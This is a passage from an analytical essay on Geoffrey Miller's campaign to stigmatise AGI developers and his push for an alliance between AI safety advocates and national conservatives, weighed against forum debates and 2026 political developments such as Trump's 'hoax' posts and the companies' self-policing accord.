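The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November and, by Bessent's account, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work. The agreement is still modest evidence for Miller, since both men saw that losing control would hurt them both and said they would avoid it. But it doesn't require either country to give up its lead. Before the meeting, Bessent also said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That could help a future ban, because countries that test models in the same way are more likely to agree on which ones are too dangerous. The same article reports that Trump was reluctant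 in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Other governments have gone a little further in writing. The French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), published on 9 November, opens by affirming a shared interest in building advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". Neither the United States nor China signed it. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed and promised shutdown mechanisms, though the French group CeSIA said the text lacked effective enforcement. Miller wants the world to shun people at some of those companies.

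Two weeks later, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) also reports that other participants urged an international effort to keep frontier models under human control and asked for shared pools of AI chips to give poorer countries more computing power. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries needed common ways to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Such methods would make a ban easier to police, but somebody would still have to propose one.

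### How stigma is supposed to work

Miller doesn't think treaties will be enough. He told Kaj Sotala on LessWrong that moral stigma is "the main lever of social power that we have". In the 2023 essay, written for a contest on whether AGI would arrive by 2043, he had already described how stigma might work. Miller argued that most forecasters ask how hard AGI is to build and assume that money and talent will keep flowing, but that the public could cut off both if it came to see AI research as evil.

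He expected the anger to start with job losses, sexual uses of AI and violence. Unemployed lawyers and accountants would have the education and the free time to organise. Stigma would then do its damage in four places:

- **Talent.** AI researchers are used to being admired. If friends, partners and parents came to see their work as shameful, many would move to other well-paid technical jobs. Miller contrasted them with people in controversial fields such as his own, who have had decades to grow thick skins.
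- **Funding.** Investors already avoid tobacco and weapons. A small AI laboratory could taint the large company that owns it, and once some shareholders sold, others would follow.
- **Suppliers.** Chip sellers, banks, lawyers, caterers and landlords would refuse to deal with AI companies so that the stigma didn't spread to them.
- **Law.** Horror at mustard gas came before the bans on chemical weapons, and disgust at human cloning came before the laws against it. People who thought AGI research was evil would also report it to the authorities, which would make a ban much easier to enforce.

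The essay took no position on whether such a backlash would be good or bad, but by the time of the talk Miller was calling for one. He had already dropped his neutrality in the comments under the essay, where he wrote that the challenge would be to get "just the right amount" of stigma, enough to pause AI for a few decades without getting researchers hurt. Another commenter doubted that anyone could control public anger that precisely, and I doubt it too.

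Moral stigma could plausibly stop a technology that few powerful people want. Human cloning offered governments and investors very little, so they lost little by giving it up. When a reader asked for examples of technologies that stigma had slowed, Miller named fields of research such as behaviour genetics and the study of intelligence. Those fields depend on universities, journals and grant funders, which are sensitive to disapproval. AI companies, by contrast, can fund their own research and pay salaries high enough to make up for a good deal of unpopularity. The same reader thought the short-term benefits of AI would be too great for a backlash to produce coordinated action.

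### Who should be stigmatised?

In September 2025 Miller wrote on LessWrong that "anyone associated with building AGI/ASI" should face stigma. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, objected that the first priority should be for people to understand the risks accurately, and that not everyone associated with AI deserves moral condemnation. Miller asked what people were supposed to do with that understanding. Even if most of the world's eight billion people accepted that ASI would probably kill them, he thought it would be too slow to wait for the next election and hope to outweigh the industry's lobbyists. He argued that stigma could work quickly, before any law or treaty, by removing the prestige of jobs building ASI even if the salaries remained.

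Habryka answered that he supported stigma, along with regulation and financial pressure, for the people responsible for building AGI and ASI. He wouldn't stigmatize someone who develops self-driving cars, or someone who is "associated" with AI only because they work on stopping it. Miller called this "all very reasonable" and said he largely agreed. He wanted better terms to distinguish makers of safe, narrow AI from people "trying to build a Sand God", because he thought only the second group needed the stigma.

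The two men agreed on more than either seemed to expect when the argument began, but their agreement weakens Miller's plan. In the 2023 essay, stigma is powerful because it spreads to people merely associated with AI, even caterers and landlords. If only those responsible for building ASI are blamed, a bank has less reason to drop an AI company as a customer. The narrower stigma is fairer but would do less damage to the industry. The two men also did not settle the hardest case, the safety researcher inside a leading AI company. Miller had said in the same thread that technical safety work is often little more than "safety-washing", a way for companies to look responsible while they press ahead.

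Miller explicitly said he wasn't calling for violence. "Stigmatization isn't violence," he wrote, and he described it as using people's instincts for moral judgement to deny status to those who would otherwise receive it. I take him at his word, and in 2023 he had argued that violence almost always damages the cause it is meant to serve. But "traitors to our nation" is an odd phrase for someone who wants only social pressure, because countries have executed people for treason and a speaker can't control how listeners act on such an accusation.

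A commenter called Matrice thought boycotts would work better than stigma. Matrice argued that AI developers mostly spend their time with other developers and like-minded technologists, so the disapproval of strangers would hardly affect them. Far more people use the big technology companies' products than know anyone who builds AGI, and changing a browser or installing an ad blocker asks much less of them than cutting off a friend. Matrice claimed the race would end overnight if the companies' revenues collapsed.

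Miller replied that hundreds of millions of people won't suddenly abandon Gmail or Windows. Matrice pointed out that Miller had just asked everyone to imagine a world in which most of humanity expected ASI to kill it, which would make it much easier to build and adopt alternatives. Matrice had the stronger argument, because Miller assumed a persuaded public when he judged stigma but today's public when he judged boycotts. Miller ended by allowing that boycotts might be a "useful auxiliary strategy", and nothing prevents people from trying both stigma and boycotts.

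### The evidence so far

The 2026 polls suggest that the public now has the fear Miller's plan needs, but people can worry about a technology without regarding its makers as evil.

Spending has moved in the opposite direction from the one Miller described, with the largest technology companies spending far more on AI in 2026 than the year before. The effect on talent is harder to judge. One reader of the 2023 essay thought that many bright rationalists and effective altruists would already be building AI if they didn't believe it was wrong. If so, moral objections do keep some people out. But people still working at AI companies signed the July 2026 warning about runaway development. Altman, Amodei and Musk have also called for slower development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to go at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*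 (2026). If people can warn the public about their own work without losing their jobs or others' respect, the work doesn't carry much stigma.

None of this refutes the 2023 essay, because Miller expected the backlash over unemployment to take 5 to 20 years. But he also told NatCon that many AI leaders expect AGI within 10 years. In 2023, a commenter called havequick argued that people may only rally against AI once they realise it is about to take their jobs, and that by then the machines may be nearly able to do so, at which point workers lose the power to strike or bargain. Anger over unemployment, the most reliable kind in Miller's scheme, could therefore come too late to help.

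The stigma would also have to reach China. Miller wrote in 2023 that global regulation is probably impossible without global stigma, and he admitted in the comments that nobody knows whether moral instincts can be organised across billions of people. He thought a few million committed activists might be enough. If nearly all of them are American, they will slow American companies first. Anyone in Washington who believes China is still racing to build superintelligence will then cite that as a reason to ignore them.

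## Can AI safety advocates and national conservatives work together?

A global ban needs the support of governments, and Republicans controlled the US government when Miller spoke. He told LessWrong readers that national conservatives had real influence in Washington. He wrote that readers who wanted to beat accelerationists such as David Sacks and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen could do so through conservatives who already favoured AI regulation, treaties or a pause.

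One reader wrote, "Do we need to ally with these people? Jesus". Another said yes, because an ally doesn't have to be a friend. This reader argued that when somebody offers to help save the world, "you hold your nose and shake their hand", as America did when it fought alongside the Soviet Union in the Second World War.

The wartime alliance only had to last until its enemies surrendered, and it fell apart soon afterwards. A ban on ASI has no such end point, so safety advocates need partners who will still want it in ten or twenty years.

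### Would the conservatives stay?

A commenter called dr_s doubted that the two groups could work together, for two reasons. First, many of the complaints in The Verge's article seemed to be about AI disagreeing with conservatives on politics, which a company can fix without making AI any safer. Grok was already one attempt, and dr_s expected Sam Altman to make another if OpenAI's survival depended on it. dr_s thought most of the critics would then be satisfied with a "MAGA AI". Second, dr_s called the movement's loyalty to Trump a "single point of failure", because safety advocates would lose many of these allies if he came out in favour of AI.

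Miller asked how many MAGA supporters dr_s had actually talked to about AI safety. dr_s had relied on thin evidence, namely the quotations in the article and the movement's behaviour over other issues. But Miller's sample was skewed, since he had spent three days among people who chose to attend a conference full of talks against the technology industry. Another commenter, ChristianKl, noted that Miller was a poor guide to MAGA because he already belonged to the AI safety community. Miller blamed that community for having so few conservatives. He said many left-leaning people in technology assume that MAGA supporters are too stupid to understand the subject, and he doubted that Anthropic would be keen to hire one for its safety team.

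dr_s was willing to work with religious conservatives. The Catholic Church would make a good ally, dr_s wrote, because it could be trusted to stay fairly consistent.

A right-wing chatbot probably wouldn't satisfy these critics. Before NatCon met, Trump had already responded to the complaint about bias with an executive order on which AI companies the federal government may hire. Blaze Media's *MAGA meets the machine* (2025) describes the order as an answer to supporters who saw AI as a weapon for "woke elites". NatCon's speakers attacked the industry anyway. The New Atlantis' *The Tech–Trad Alliance* traces the quarrel to different ideas of what a person is. Traditionalists think people become good by listening to their elders, working at a skill and submitting to a particular kind of formation. A machine that supplies every answer on demand removes the reasons to do these things, even if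 its opinions are conservative.

### Is there enough to agree on?

Another LessWrong commenter asked what the alliance would be about. The commenter thought national conservatives wanted protection from AI in the way they wanted protection from immigration and trade, and would not support technical safety research, work on the welfare of AI systems, or technologies for defending against AI attacks. National conservatives also seemed unlikely to help with the "intelligence curse", the danger that governments and companies will neglect ordinary people once they no longer need their labour. The obvious remedy is some form of redistribution, and Miller had attacked "UBI-based communism".

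A second commenter counted 11 conservative concerns in the article, only two of which called for protectionism. Safety advocates could agree with conservatives about others, such as rule by unaccountable Silicon Valley elites and the willingness to sacrifice everything to beat China. The first commenter replied that almost none of the 11 were relevant to AI safety, and that the few relevant ones already had support from both parties or mainly from Democrats, so national conservatives would matter only as tie-breakers. The first commenter added that national conservatives had less power than they seemed to, having lost to other Republican factions over the strikes on Iran and visas for skilled workers.

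A third person in the thread wrote that none of these issues mattered much next to not building AGI, and that allies don't have to agree on everything. If conservatives want to stop AGI because it would ruin marriage, a ban would work just as well.

That is a good answer about motives, but nationalists may still object to the method. The first commenter pointed out that some nationalists want America to leave the United Nations, and doubted they would support joint controls on computing power with China. A purely national ban would make sense only if every other country independently decided to ban it too. Miller's plan would require inspectors, and many in his audience object to foreign inspectors on principle. The White House science adviser's later warning about a "globalist scheme of control" suggests this obstacle is real. But Trump agreed to talks with Xi, so nationalists will accept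 some arrangements with Beijing, at least when they leave American companies free to build.

### Talking to one side at a time

Kaj Sotala expected to strongly upvote Miller's post, because he thought speaking to conservatives in terms of their own values was exactly what AI safety needed. He changed his mind when he read the talk. Sotala wrote that Miller introduced it by saying AI should not be a partisan issue, but then presented AI as something pushed by "Those Evil Liberals". He thought liberals who heard this might conclude that AI would be a good weapon against conservatives, and that people with no opinion about AI might start to support it just because conservatives hated it.

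Miller answered that he wanted to find arguments that appeal about equally to people with different values. Conservatives care more on average about the dignity of work and the sanctity of marriage, so he had told them how ASI would undermine both. He might talk to a liberal audience about the gap between future AI trillionaires and everyone they had put out of work.

Sotala agreed with that strategy, but he didn't think it described the talk. He drafted an alternative passage on marriage, in which the speaker says that worried liberals "are with us" on this issue. It keeps the appeal to marriage and presents liberals' worry as evidence of the danger.

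Miller's reply explains why he chose his topics, but not why he singled out political enemies. His closing lines accused lobbyists of seducing the administration into letting "our political enemies" summon demons. That language appeals to only one political side, and people on the other side can also watch the talk on YouTube. A commenter also noted that Musk had created Grok explicitly as an anti-woke AI, so it was hard to blame liberals for the product that best fitted Miller's complaint about artificial girlfriends.

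One reader defended the talk's moral tone, arguing that a culture that refuses to do evil may be harder to sway than one that keeps weighing estimated risks against estimated benefits. They cautioned that a movement against evil could also do harm and would need careful guidance. The reader thought "ASI" was too abstract for most people to act on, and that Miller should have reached out to several communities at once by starting with things people already disliked, such as mass surveillance and huge data centres in rural towns.

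### Rationalists on the list

Miller told the NatCon audience that a cult of ASI was "the common denominator" among technology workers, investors, rationalists and effective accelerationists. Sotala couldn't see how this would help build a coalition. He expected listeners who believed Miller to discount the people who had worked hardest on AI safety and governance.

Miller replied on the forum that many in the community were "very naive" and that bad actors in the AI industry were manipulating them. That may be true, but it is an odd thing to tell a conference audience with no other information about rationalists. He did not tell the audience that rationalists had done much of the early work on extinction risk.

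Another reader was surprised because Miller counted himself as a rationalist in the same discussion. Miller replied that he had never called all rationalists evil and that by "common denominator" he meant overlap. He said many rationalists had been central to the fight for AI safety, but many others had joined AI companies, often in safety jobs that did nothing to slow development, and some had become accelerationists or transhumanists who regarded humanity as disposable.

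The overlap exists, but a "common denominator" is something that every member of a list shares, so the natural reading is that rationalists as a group worship ASI. The reader who raised the objection suspected a political motive, perhaps that Miller wanted to show loyalty to new allies or to protect himself in case another conservative exposed him as a rationalist. Miller didn't confirm either guess, and the reader dropped the matter but still found the choice baffling. The wording lost Miller goodwill among the people he was asking to join the alliance, which he could have avoided by leaving out one word.

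### Did Miller share his audience's fears?

On the EA Forum, a reader called David asked whether Miller really opposed atheism and transhumanism, which would be slightly surprising in an evolutionary psychologist. David disliked national conservatism but was happy for anyone to warn anyone about an AI takeover. But if Miller was only pretending to share his listeners' fears, that seemed to David "a bit disrespectful and manipulative".

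In his reply, Miller said he now calls himself an agnostic because he thinks there is a slight chance that the world is a computer simulation, and whoever wrote it would be no different from a god to its inhabitants. This reasoning would have puzzled most of the priests and ministers at the conference.

Miller said he didn't object to various reproductive technologies, research on regenerative medicine, or polygenic screening, which estimates an embryo's traits from many genes at once. He accepted people using genetic selection to make each generation a little healthier or smarter. He opposed replacing humanity with ASIs that would colonise the galaxy faster, and he thought much of transhumanism had merged with the accelerationist movement, which welcomes this. He also said that many atheists in AI safety had been too dismissive of religion to reach religious people.

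This clears Miller of the main charge. A man who doesn't believe in God can sincerely think that ASI would damage religion and that this would be a loss. But when he said "our faith", he claimed to share a faith he doesn't have. Many in the audience would also have objected to his acceptance of screening embryos for intelligence, had they known about it. A religious ally who learns these things later has some reason to wonder what else Miller tailored to his audience.

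Miller's manners also caused a quarrel. When someone called him a member of the rationalist community in good standing, Oliver Habryka disagreed, citing the insults in his posts on X. Miller answered that he used X for influence and persuasion, and that its standards differed from LessWrong's. He was angry that Habryka called his posts "overly aggressive", because a gunman had just killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Habryka had also accused him of calling for violence, but couldn't find an example that clearly did so and apologised in case he was wrong. Another commenter argued that Habryka swore at people on X more than Miller did. The commenter added that conservatives might be reading the thread to decide whether they wanted such allies, and that conservatives had more to bargain with than rationalists did.

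### The populists gain ground

For several months in 2026, Miller's reading of the right looked better than his critics'. The Institute for Family Studies' *Could MAGA Turn Trump Against AI* describes an administration that had let the industry do as it liked for a year and now faced an AI safety movement within MAGA. Sacks announced in March that he was stepping away from his White House role. Reports followed that Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, were pushing for guardrails. The American Conservative, a populist-right magazine, reported a conservative backlash against the administration's AI policy, including an appeal from more than 60 Trump allies.

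The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, republished *Trusting the market on AI isn't conservative. It's dangerous* (Thayer, 2026). In it, Thayer argues that conservatives have traditionally passed laws to protect families, wages and national security when markets failed to protect them.

Nicastro (2026), in *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, divided conservatives into three camps that August and called one of them the Skeptics. They tend to be religious or populist, and include Josh Hawley and Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah. They worry about lost jobs, concentrated power and the effects on children and communities. According to Nicastro, they tend to favour limiting children's access to chatbots or restricting data centre construction. This is consistent with the view of the commenter who found little overlap with AI safety. None of these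 policies would ban ASI, although restricting data centres would slow everyone who needs them.

On 9 September 2026 Joe Allen, who had interviewed Miller for *War Room* a year earlier, debated Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist and co-founder of Palantir. *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) described the crowd as hard-right. Allen called data centres incubators for "algorithmic immigrants" who had already broken out and invaded other companies. He said technology companies were taking over education and making relationships more synthetic. He also said ordinary people had to live with decisions that billionaires made without consulting them, so only government could help. Lonsdale replied that AI belonged to an American tradition that included the railroads and the 747, and suggested that Chinese influence operations were behind the complaints. Allen noted that part of this claim rested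 on a report about 200 little-seen accounts.

Smith thought Allen had dominated. Allen's arguments closely resembled Miller's NatCon talk, including the comparison of AI with immigrants, but nothing in Smith's account connects the two. Allen had covered transhumanism for Bannon's programme and had interviewed Nate Soares, a leading rationalist writer on extinction risk, around the time of Miller's talk. He could easily have arrived at the same rhetoric on his own.

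### Trump takes a side

Five days after the debate, Trump wrote six posts calling the idea that AI could destroy the world a hoax. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that he compared it to the "Global Warming Scam" and the investigation of his links to Russia. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and he called opponents of AI and data centres "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers". A year earlier, Miller had wanted conservatives to call ASI developers traitors. Trump made the same accusation against the other side, to a much larger audience.

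The posts came after Amodei, Altman and Musk called for slower development. Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic and told a crowd of technology executives by speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over". Sacks, whom Basu still described as an influential adviser, had blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex".

This was close to the test that dr_s had proposed. Trump didn't switch sides, since he had supported AI from the start, but he now made support for AI a question of loyalty to him. Nicastro (2026) reported in *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* that congressional Republicans, the Pentagon, pro-Trump influencers and Palantir executives amplified the message. Bannon did not go along with it. That same week he and Bernie Sanders headlined a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. Allen's side of the movement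 had organised too, and a right-wing group called Humans First had planned a "Data Center Revolt" bus tour starting in Dallas.

So dr_s was wrong about the activists and largely right about the people in office. That is a problem for Miller, who had recommended conservatives as allies because they held power. Bannon can draw a crowd, but he has no vote in Congress. In 2026 the Senate had 53 Republicans, and most bills needed 60 votes to get past a filibuster. A safety bill that every Democrat supported would have needed 13 Republican votes, and 20 to override a veto.

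Nicastro also noticed that the president's supporters were testing effective altruism as a domestic enemy, whose coordinated influence they could blame for any doubts about AI. Sotala had worried that Miller's talk would lead conservatives to distrust the AI safety community. Trump's allies were now spreading that distrust to a far larger audience, though no source suggests that they got it from Miller.

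### An accord with the companies

On 29 September, two weeks after rejecting guardrails, Trump signed an accord with the heads of the leading AI companies. Amodei, whom he had mocked as a "perfect little angel", signed it alongside Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to adopt internal controls, hire independent auditors to check them, and set up board committees to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

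In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That understates the role of outside audits, which are more than Trump had been willing to accept two weeks before. But nobody outside the companies can force them to act on an auditor's findings. Miller had asked conservatives to ruin the industry's influence in Washington, yet its leaders were at the White House agreeing on how to supervise themselves.

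Rugaber and colleagues reported that the meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI, and mentioned opposition in both parties to data centres. The midterm elections were five weeks away, so pressure from voters is the more likely cause of the change in tone. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that Trump still backed rapid construction and had told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". If that usage catches on, a campaign to make superintelligence a dirty word will sound like a campaign against the ordinary AI software people use at work.

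### Has AI safety become a partisan cause?

AI was becoming a partisan issue by September 2026, though not in the way Sotala feared. He thought conservative hostility to AI might push liberals towards it, but Smith found Democrats increasingly united behind more government intervention, while Republicans were divided. The president had then given his own party a reason to treat concern about AI as a Democratic trick.

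Yet a majority of his 2024 voters took the danger seriously in that month's Politico poll, so safety advocates still have a large conservative audience. Miller was right that most advocates had neglected it. The voters' concern may not last, because a president's repeated attacks can change what his supporters tell pollsters.

Data centres may be the easiest place to start. *Trump Says AI Doesn't Need More Guardrails* (Schwartz, 2026) cites a March Gallup poll in which nearly half of Americans strongly opposed building them locally. The LessWrong reader who told Miller to begin with rural data centres had picked the issue that would unite both parties' voters. Opponents don't need to share a religion or a view of transhumanism, or even to have heard of ASI, but many will be satisfied if the company builds the data centre in another county.
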